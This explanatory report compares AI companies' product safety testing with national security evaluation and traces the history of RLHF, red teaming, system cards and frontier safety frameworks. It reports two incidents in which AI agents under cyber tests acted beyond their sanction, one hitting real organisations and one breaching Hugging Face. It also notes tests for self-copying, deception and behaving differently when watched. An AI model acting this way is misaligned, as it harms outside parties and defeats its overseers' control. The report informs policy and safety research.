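# Private AI product safety work: its origins, its motives, and whether it can meet national security evaluation needs

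## What product safety work and national security evaluation each try to find out

Product safety work is the research, testing and safeguards an AI company uses to keep its product from harming or failing its users, or embarrassing the company. National security evaluation tests whether an AI model could give hostile states, criminals or terrorists serious new abilities, or could itself act in ways that endanger a country. The two share many methods, and the same model may go through both.

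For example, when the US company Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in 2026, it also published a system card, a document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic reported whether the model's answers followed the company's usage policy, whether they were safe for children and for users' wellbeing, and whether they showed bias. Opus 5 did about as well on these as the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reported on the model's cyber capability, its skill at finding flaws in software and exploiting them to break into systems. Opus 5 had improved at finding flaws but was well behind another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, at exploiting them.

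A company doing product safety work wants to know whether its model will give customers wrong, abusive or unlawful answers, while a security agency wants to know whether the model would let a capable adversary do something they could not do before. Answering one question gives little information about the other, since a model can be polite and accurate with every customer and still be able to write a working attack on a hospital's network.

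Product safety work and national security evaluation address the same categories of AI risk at different levels of severity. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual classification, which sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on jobs. Product teams work on the everyday end of the first two categories, for example scams and unreliable answers. National security evaluators work on the severe end: weapons, major cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape their operators' control.

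### The testers

Developers test their own models during training and before release, and can examine them more closely than anyone else. In the United States, the industry "has been largely entrusted to police itself", according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Independent evaluators are private bodies outside the developer that test its models or audit its safety practices. Two of the best known are METR, a research non-profit, and Apollo Research.

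The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department's model-testing unit, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It leads unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical dangers, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*. Companies take part by voluntary agreement, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI among them. By October 2026 the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, using President Trump's preferred term for AI, but most of its published work carries the older name.

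The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British government's model-testing body. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it has evaluated frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) since November 2023. Its budget is about eight times CAISI's $10 million a year.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the NSA's director decides which systems are "covered frontier models", meaning models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold.

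### Where the two kinds of testing differ

For most products, the person at risk is the buyer. Testing before sale suits such products, and METR's January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* gives crash tests for cars, choking tests for toys and clinical trials for medical devices as examples. Powerful AI models also create externalities, which are costs or benefits to people who are neither the buyer nor the seller. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network, the criminal is the customer, but the hospital is harmed. A test of how well the model serves its users would count that conversation as a success.

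Some of the harms on METR's list can happen without any customer using the model. A foreign state could steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. An employee could misuse the model before its release, or the model could pursue a goal that nobody gave it. Pre-deployment testing, or testing a model before customers get it, may come too late for any of these. METR still thinks such testing is necessary, but objects that companies and evaluators have built too much of their safety policy around the release date.

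A case of this kind occurred during a government test. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. The institute disclosed in its *Incident Report* that some of the AI agents under test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The incident is good evidence for METR's point about timing. It also counts against any assumption that testing is harmless when a government does it. In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten voluntary practices for such events in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The NSA took part through its Super Intelligence Security Center.

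The harms also differ in how often they happen, which affects how many conversations a tester needs to sample. Suppose a chatbot gives an abusive answer once in every 1,000 conversations. A tester who samples 3,000 ordinary conversations has a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one such answer (1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.95), and can sample again to check whether a fix worked. Customers will report some of what the tester missed.

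Sampling ordinary conversations is a poor way to find out whether a model would help someone attack a power grid. Perhaps one user in many millions wants to attempt such an attack, so the sample will almost certainly leave that person out. Such a person also keeps trying. If a safeguard blocks 99 per cent of harmful requests and attempts are independent, someone who makes 200 attempts has a probability of 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 per cent, of getting through at least once. This is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent and a company can close an account after the first few. But it shows why a 99 per cent refusal rate could be good enough for insults but too low for help with cyberattacks. The attacker may need only one success, and the damage may be too great to accept as a way of learning what to fix in the next version.

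Product testers and security evaluators differ in what they count as a pass. Product testers can usually compare a new model with the old one, as Anthropic did with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, to see whether the rate of bad answers has gone up. Security evaluators look for *uplift*, which is how much a model adds to what a person could do with a search engine, textbooks and existing software. The most direct way to measure uplift is an experiment in which one group of people attempts a task with the model and a similar group attempts it without. This is slow and expensive, and the baseline shifts while the experiment runs because the tools available to everyone keep improving.

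Evaluators have not settled how to measure uplift. On 24 November 2026 the US government published draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. In biology, tests have sometimes been inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. The danger was so large that this uncertainty was enough to make the companies act, though they still released the models.

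Cyber capability is easier to score. UK AISI uses 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, covering skills such as web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished form). Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports average pass rates on the expert-level tasks of 71.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 68.6 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 52.4 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.4. The institute also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with planted flaws. UK AISI explains that a model has to carry out a whole multi-step attack on these networks by itself, starting from the intruder's first entry. A high score is good news for a customer who wants to secure a network, but it may worry a security agency. Neither test measures uplift directly, because the same score could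 mean a new ability for an amateur but only a saving of time for a professional hacking team that can already do everything in the expert tier.

Product testers and national security evaluators may also need to test different things. Product testers need to know how the model behaves as customers will get it, with its safeguards on. Claude Fable 5, the more restricted counterpart of Mythos 5, has automated filters, called classifiers, that detect cyber use and pass the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that with these filters on, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, while Mythos 5 is far better than Opus 4.8 at developing exploits. In the next version, the two products are the same model apart from Fable's classifiers, according to the LessWrong review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. Anthropic described the pair as having the strongest cyber capabilities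 of any model it had released. An evaluator who tested only Fable could badly underestimate what someone who stole the weights could do, since the thief could run the model without the filters. For this reason, UK AISI tests some models with safety filters off and access to the open internet, conditions that contributed nothing to customers' safety and made the July incident possible.

Product safety work and national security evaluation require different knowledge. To find out whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice or insults its users, a company needs doctors, lawyers, speakers of many languages and its own records of how people use the product. To judge how much a model would help cyberattackers, an evaluator has to know how they work, which systems they would target and what they can already do, and governments keep part of that secret. The knowledge needed also varies by field. NIST's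 *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for developers, has separate appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse. CAISI's task force on national security testing began with experts from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health, and by May 2026 it drew on more than ten agencies, according to NIST.

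Secrecy extends to the results. Companies publish system cards partly so that customers will trust the product, and UK AISI publishes many of its scores. The NSA's benchmark, however, is classified, and the executive order provides for sharing its assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Breaking Defense (2026) points out that a developer cannot opt out of the assessment, although handing over the model for government testing is voluntary. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that the benchmark is one "you can't see or contest". Secrecy has a fair reason, since a detailed account of which attacks a model can perform would help attackers, and developers could train their models to the test, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the work.

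CAISI's evaluations are unclassified, but the public sees fewer of them than it used to. In June 2026 officials told the centre to pause public reports of its model reviews while the government put the executive order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relied on the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources. ABC News seems to have overstated the change when it wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, since the notices listed by NIST include one on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August.

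### Where they overlap

Refusing to help an attacker serves both purposes, because it spares the company a scandal and denies the attacker a tool. Under Anthropic's rules, Opus 5 will look for flaws in source code, the readable text of a program, because the people who ask for this are often trying to fix their own software. It will not look for flaws in compiled binaries, the finished files that run on a computer, because attackers make more use of that. The rule suits Anthropic's customers in cyber defence and probably suits a security agency too. But it is based on what most people do, and an attacker can read the source code of any open-source program.

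Both kinds of work use red teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. After its staff and outsiders red-teamed Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic concluded that breaking them was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". A product team could reasonably release a model on that finding, but a security agency would also ask who could break the safeguards, and a hostile state's hackers are among the most likely candidates.

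Product safety work covers a company's own products, but a security agency has to consider every model an adversary could obtain. Even if one company's models refused every harmful request, a country would still be exposed to other companies' models. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, which describes Anthropic's programme to prepare cyber defenders for such models, the company expected many others to match Claude Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, and warned that they might release their models without safeguards against misuse.

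### Three views of who should evaluate

Because product safety work and national security evaluation overlap, some people think companies have enough reason to do the national security evaluation themselves, as an extension of what they already do for their customers. Others agree that private organizations can do the work but want independent evaluators to do it instead of the developer, perhaps with insurers requiring the checks. A third group thinks government should do it, because government is responsible for national security and holds the secret information that some of the tests require.

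Much of the disagreement is about whether commercial incentives lead companies to prevent harm to people who aren't their customers. A company loses customers when its chatbot insults them, but it is less clear what it loses when someone uses its model to attack a hospital, particularly if nobody can trace the attack to the model. People also disagree about whether companies will follow voluntary norms under competition, because if one delays a release for a month of testing, a rival may release first. Executive Order 14409 does not settle this, as it rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory licence for new models.

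Finding the dangers takes knowledge as well as good motives. A developer knows its model better than any outsider does, but a security agency knows more about what adversaries can already do, and measuring uplift requires both kinds of knowledge.

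## How product work grew into safety research and industry norms

Between 2017 and 2023, companies developed most of their current methods for testing and restraining AI models. Some of these methods were responses to customers' complaints. Others came from researchers who worried about AI that people could not control, and who started their work before there were products to protect. The two motives mixed early, often in the same people, so a history of the field that considered only commercial motives would be misleading.

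### Training on human preferences

After its initial training on web text, a language model has learned only to continue a passage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model that responds to a question about the capital of France with more questions, about Germany and Italy, when a customer just wants the answer "Paris". Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) did much to turn such models into products. It trains a model to give the answers people prefer, using a second model trained to predict those preferences.

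The method took its modern form in 2017, when nobody was selling chatbots of this kind. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to teach simulated robots and game-playing programs tasks that are easy to recognise but hard to define, such as a backflip. The researchers showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. About an hour of these judgements was enough to teach the backflip, and people had to judge less than 1 per cent of what the programs did.

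Five years later OpenAI applied the method to its language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how it worked. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, and OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single number as its score. The scores predict people's choices through this formula:

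P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the rewards for answers A and B. If the rewards are equal, the formula gives a 50 per cent chance that a person prefers A. If A's reward is higher by 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the chance is 1/1.37, or 73 per cent. A gap of 3 gives 95 per cent. Chess rating systems similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict who will win.

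Training adjusts the rewards to make the choices people made as likely as possible under the model. Suppose the model predicts A with 73 per cent confidence. The penalty is −ln(0.73), about 0.31, if the contractor chose A, and −ln(0.27), about 1.31, if the contractor chose B. Surprising choices therefore change the reward model more. Only the gap between rewards matters, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. This means a reward model can rank answers, but its scale has no fixed point above which an answer counts as safe.

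In the last step, InstructGPT answered about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the training made high-scoring answers more likely. Too much of this training produces strange text that still scores well, so OpenAI subtracted a penalty from the score that grew as the model moved away from its starting version.

The contractors preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT, which had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent if GPT-3 was also given some examples. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the source text, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time and GPT-3 41 per cent. The preference training of the largest model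 took less than 2 per cent of the computing used to train GPT-3. These models are long obsolete, but the result meant that a company at the time could please its customers more by training on preferences than by building a model 100 times larger.

The gains in safety were smaller. InstructGPT gave about 25 per cent fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect, but did no better without that instruction. When a user asked for toxic answers, InstructGPT gave more of them than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues had told the contractors to put helpfulness first during training. They had also asked whether each answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because the contractors had to guess how people would use the answer. Instead, the contractors marked whether the answer was inappropriate for a customer assistant. Security agencies are mostly interested in an answer's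 consequences, which are much harder to judge from a single answer than whether it is appropriate.

The researchers had motives well beyond sales. Christiano and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had warned that AI systems might pursue objectives different from people's. Ouyang and colleagues worked in OpenAI's alignment team, and they describe RLHF as a building block in several proposals for controlling AI more capable than humans. They also thought that working with real customers would quickly show them which methods failed, in a way that more abstract research could not. In this case, concern about future AI came before the product, which then provided data and a way to test the methods.

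Other developers were slow to adopt RLHF. OpenAI credited it with much of the success of ChatGPT, released in November 2022. But Lambert recalls that many companies doubted they needed it, and that open research groups could not afford the human data, which cost $100,000 to $1 million. By late 2023, developers needed some kind of preference training to release a good model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes RLHF as a technique that all the leading companies use.

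RLHF is now one of several stages of training. Direct preference optimization (May 2023) trains the language model on the pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces many human judgements with those of a model that follows written principles. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, connect this to the more recent use of rubrics, which are lists of criteria, often written for a single question. A rubric for a medical question might weight accuracy at 0.5, advice about when to see a doctor at 0.3 and clarity at 0.2. An accurate, clear answer that left out this advice would score 0.7. The developer can see why the answer lost marks, which a single RLHF score does not reveal. However, a model can also learn to satisfy the wording of a criterion and miss its purpose.

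For mathematics and programming, developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the answer is right, without using human preferences. Some developers also train several specialist models, nine or more in the cases Lambert lists, and teach a final model to imitate them all. These newer methods have no special connection with safety. They have made models better at programming, which is much of what an attacker needs to break into a computer system.

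### Usage policies, filters and red teaming

A model that follows instructions will also follow bad ones, which Ouyang and colleagues considered perhaps the greatest limitation of InstructGPT. OpenAI also needed controls outside the model. When it opened GPT-3 to customers in 2020, it kept the model on its own servers, admitted people from a waiting list and set rules for what they could build. Such usage policies typically ban spam, fraud and harassment. They are partly ordinary terms of service, because a company wants to be able to cut off customers who bring it bad publicity or legal trouble. Content filters, or classifiers, enforce the rules by blocking prompts and answers that seem to break them.

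Anthropic later adapted these tools to much worse dangers. In the public history of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) describes a four-layer plan from October 2024 for models that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. First, Anthropic would vet the few partners who needed looser safeguards, for example to do safety testing. Second, for everyone else, classifiers would check prompts and answers in real time, scoring each answer as the model wrote it so that customers did not have to wait. Third, a model that was cheap to run would scan the conversations more slowly and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. Fourth, if someone found a jailbreak, a way round the safeguards, Anthropic would retrain the classifiers against it.

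A company moderating an ordinary chatbot might have drawn up the same plan for different subject matter, with the same concern about delay. The number of layers is the main adjustment for the severity of the harm, since the slower checks give the company another chance to notice a persistent attacker.

The term "red teaming" comes from Cold War military exercises in which a red team played the Soviet side. Computer security firms later adopted it for the attacks that clients pay them to attempt. AI companies got an early lesson in why they needed red teaming in March 2016, when Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from people on Twitter. Users got it to post racist abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Tests with cooperative users would probably not have revealed the problem, because the people who caused it did so deliberately.

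Ouyang and colleagues suggested a similar exercise for language models, in which people would look for a model's worst behaviour, label it and add it to the training data. Anthropic published a collection of almost 39,000 red-team attacks the same year. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it brought in more than 50 outside experts, including specialists in cybersecurity, biological risk and international security. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. Companies had begun red teaming to avoid another Tay, but within a few years they were also using it to check whether models had weapons knowledge or could escape human control.

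### Staged release and system cards

OpenAI was not yet selling access to its models when it announced GPT-2 in February 2019, so it had no customers to please. It published the smallest of four versions and held back the largest, saying that people might use it to produce fake news, spam or impersonations. It released the other three in May, August and November. This *staged release* gave OpenAI and outside researchers a few months at each step to look for misuse before a more capable version came out. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers had thought from the start that the company was exaggerating the danger, and a few suspected a publicity stunt.

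The episode is weak evidence on whether staging prevents harm, since there seems to have been little harm to prevent. But it made it respectable for a developer to hold a model back because of what other people might do with it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield while all three were at OpenAI, included a willingness to delay a release in its definition of responsible development.

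With GPT-3, OpenAI found a form of the practice that suited a business. GPT-2 could not be recalled once its files were public, but OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers and sold access to it. This let the company admit users gradually, watch what they did and shut them out if necessary. Because the arrangement served both safety and commerce, it is hard to say how much each contributed to the decision. Anthropic's Project Glasswing rests on similar reasoning.

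System cards developed from *model cards*, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed in 2018. A model card is a short document explaining what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. Mitchell and her colleagues were mainly worried about bias, for example in face recognition software that is accurate on average but often wrong about darker-skinned women. OpenAI extended the idea to the whole product, including filters and access rules, in its system cards for the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022 and for GPT-4 in 2023.

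The cards have since grown much longer, and most of the added material has little to do with customers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about 13 pages on tests that a product team would recognise, covering answers to users under 18, jailbreaks, health advice and false statements. About 50 pages follow on whether the model obeys restrictions, deceives people or behaves differently when tested, and on whether people can monitor its reasoning. UK AISI and Apollo Research contributed to this part. The chapter on dangerous capabilities begins on page 71.

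Companies also use test results to sell their models. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) says that parts of the evaluation system grew out of efforts to market new models by their scores on coding benchmarks and mathematics tests. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the defence contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that evaluations lean towards a "performance-only view", and that many don't measure how often a model introduces security flaws into software. Curi does not trace any particular test to a marketing department, but the claim is plausible for tests of general ability, since buyers of programming assistants will want to see the scores. It is less plausible for tests of weapons knowledge or deception, where a high score is bad publicity. Cyber tests fall in between, since some customers want a high score.

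### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a company's written policy linking dangerous capability levels to the tests and safeguards they require. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year. A company cannot be sure what its next model will be able to do, so it decides how to respond before it has a finished model that it is eager to sell.

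OpenAI's version is the Preparedness Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces much of its second edition. That edition sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, measured against a fixed baseline of what they could do with the tools of 2021.

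OpenAI then has to test whether a model has reached a threshold. A careless test will miss abilities the model has, so testers try to draw out its full capability, for example by letting it reason at length or taking the best of many attempts. Developers call this *elicitation*, and it is easy to get wrong. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its own tests had left out both of these techniques.

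OpenAI may not release a High model until it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it must have suitable security while developing the model. A Critical model also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, and OpenAI must stop developing the model if those safeguards are inadequate. OpenAI decides what counts as sufficient.

Astra, the model that OpenAI released as GPT-6, went through this sequence in 2026. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had early evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. It was also dealing with a separate incident, in which an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a cyber test and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI restricted network access and permissions in its research systems and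 paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the additional monitoring required about 20 per cent more computing.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating in *Path to Astra*. It had concluded that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had never given a model this rating before, and the rating required stronger safeguards for the release. OpenAI published the system card two days later.

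This is fairly good evidence that a framework can affect what a company does, since pausing a large training run is expensive. It is weaker evidence that the framework constrained OpenAI against its will, because OpenAI judged the capability and the safeguards itself, decided how long to pause, and was rewriting the framework at the same time. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described controls that begin when a model is still in research and continue through internal use to public release. This partly addresses METR's complaint about the focus on release dates.

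METR compared the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. All twelve included safeguards on release, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates, and eleven covered the protection of model weights from theft. Capability thresholds, the timing of tests and conditions for halting a release each appeared in nine. Only eight gave conditions for halting development, and only seven included a commitment to elicit a model's full capability in tests. The last figure is probably the most worrying, because a threshold is of little use if the test understates what the model can do.

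Companies also revise their frameworks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. METR's comparison covered version 2.2, which Anthropic replaced with a complete rewrite in February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has rules for external review of the reports and an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause development even where the policy did not require it.

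Customers' needs explain little of this. The most common concerns in the frameworks are biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research, and some companies also plan for models that copy themselves across servers or deceive their developers. Researchers had been writing about such dangers for years before chatbots had much of a market. Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, wrote a framework that looks more like product safety work, covering malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. If the other frameworks had come mainly from commercial need, more of them would probably resemble Cohere's.

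### How the practices became industry norms

The field was small, and people took their methods with them when they changed jobs. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on human preferences, left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Amanda Askell, who had worked on both InstructGPT and the 2019 paper on responsible development, also moved to Anthropic. Paul Christiano, the 2017 paper's lead author, founded the Alignment Research Center, and its evaluation team later became METR. So METR, which proposed frontier safety frameworks, and Anthropic, which was the first company to adopt one, both had roots in the same small group at OpenAI. Curi reports that an Anthropic employee recently left for METR, and that Christiano has joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. Some White House officials see such ties as a reason to distrust the evaluators.

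Companies also copied one another. Anthropic wrote that it hoped others would draw on its policy in writing their own. OpenAI published a first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

Askell and colleagues had argued that companies have a reason to act together, because each might prefer to be careful but fear that a less careful rival would overtake it. They thought companies were more likely to cooperate if they trusted one another and would lose little if a rival did not cooperate. Their suggestions included joint research and more openness to outside oversight. In June 2022 Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published joint practices for deploying language models. They recommended that developers set and enforce usage rules, test for harmful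 behaviour, document known weaknesses and share what they learned. The three companies already did most of these things for their own products, and their statement set no thresholds or conditions for halting.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. This industry body funds safety research and develops common testing practices. Its concerns, which include biological and cyber risks, are closer to national security than those of the 2022 statement.

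In July 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies agreed to have internal and external testers red-team their models before release, including for biological and cyber risks, to protect unreleased model weights, and to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations. Eight more companies signed in September. A few developers already followed some of these practices, including red teaming and publishing system cards, and now much of the industry had publicly promised to adopt them.

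At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frontier safety frameworks. They promised to define which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Four more companies have joined since, according to METR. The pledge spread the practice well beyond the American companies that had started it, and the twelve frameworks METR lists include those of Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. Twelve is still fewer than the twenty companies that signed, and the count does not show whether the signatories kept their other promises.

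Legislators have since made some of these promises mandatory. GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, although each developer still writes its own framework and chooses the thresholds.

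## The view that companies have reason enough to test their own models

Some people largely approve of developers setting their own thresholds and running their own tests, because an AI company that neglected safety would lose customers, pay damages and have trouble keeping its best researchers. If these losses are large enough, the company will test its models carefully without anyone forcing it to, and it can start earlier and look more closely than an outsider could.

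### What a careless company could lose

Businesses can be held liable for what their chatbots tell customers. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The sum was trivial, but an airline has millions of passengers and would presumably pay more for a chatbot that made fewer such mistakes. There is little public evidence of how much more. A more reliable model is usually more capable too, so even a high price would not show whether the buyer was paying for reliability or capability.

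Some business buyers want more than the developer's word. Curi reports that many companies, including Booz Allen, evaluate AI systems for clients. Developers also seek certificates to reassure buyers. In January 2025, for example, Anthropic obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Auditors check whether a company has sound procedures for assessing and controlling risk. The certificate is useful to a bank's purchasing department, but it is weak evidence of what a particular model could help an attacker do. Buyers may not be demanding much yet, since Booz Allen's head of AI complained that many evaluations ignore how much a model's answers vary from one prompt to another. Supporters of the view expect demand to grow as it did in cybersecurity, where firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks built large businesses once break-ins became expensive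 for their clients.

A scandal can change a company's behaviour quickly. In late December 2025, people on X began using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to produce sexualised images of real people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million such images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. In January, xAI restricted the feature amid public outrage and an investigation by California's attorney general. But people had been using Grok to undress women in photographs since at least May 2025, so xAI seems to have responded more to the scandal than to the misuse itself.

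Lawsuits have become a serious threat to OpenAI in particular. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him explore methods of suicide. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September. It replied to the suit that he had been at risk before he used the chatbot and had broken its terms of use. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, also announced new safety features after families sued it, and later agreed to settle several of the cases.

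By August 2026 OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits over deaths, mental distress and public nuisance, according to Axios' *AI+* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs filed new suits in a single week that October. The states used the same lawyers, and many of their claims resemble those that Meta had settled in August over teenagers' use of social media. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the private plaintiffs, announced three negligence suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. Other cases concern ordinary errors. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a man's allegation that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to put off treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. These are allegations, and nobody yet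 knows what the lawsuits will cost OpenAI.

How liability affects testing depends partly on the legal rule. Under *strict liability*, a company pays for the harm its defective product does even if it was careful. Under *negligence*, the plaintiff has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to show fault in a company's testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which gives the company reason to test both to prevent accidents and to defend itself in court. However, a test report can also prove that the company knew about a danger when it released the model, so fear of lawsuits might make some companies reluctant to test for dangers.

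The last motive is pressure from staff. Notebookcheck reports that more than 1,290 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. Few people can do this work and any rival would hire them, so their employers have reason to listen. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, confirmed some of this reporting and wrote that the company had pushed back its releases and delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks.

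Staff pressure probably does more for national security than the other motives, because these employees worry about catastrophes as well as customers. But the letter is awkward evidence for the view, because its signatories know their employers' incentives from the inside and asked the government for help.

### A model of how much safety a company will buy

Safety costs money, so a company has to decide how much is enough. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how much a company that cared only about profit would choose.

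Tsoy describes one provider that owns a language model and several client firms that use it in competing products, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. The language model cuts each agency's costs but sometimes causes an accident, such as bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation or brings a fine. Training on more safety data, meaning examples that teach the model to avoid such mistakes, makes accidents rarer.

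The provider first decides how much safety data to collect for everyone. It then bargains with each firm over the fee for using the model. Next, each firm decides how much more data to collect for its own version, and finally how much to produce. Tsoy solves this backwards from production because each decision depends on what the provider and the firms expect to happen afterwards.

A firm whose version of the model has k units of safety data behind it loses bA/k^β to accidents. One more unit of data saves it about βbA/k^(β+1) and costs λ. The firm should keep adding data until the saving has fallen to the cost, which happens at this target:

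k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

- k is the total safety data behind the firm's version of the model.
- b is the accident penalty, which is how much imperfect safety training adds to the firm's cost for each item it sells.
- A is how much the firm's total profit falls when its cost per item rises by one dollar. It depends on the size of the market and the strength of competition.
- λ (lambda) is the price of one unit of safety data.
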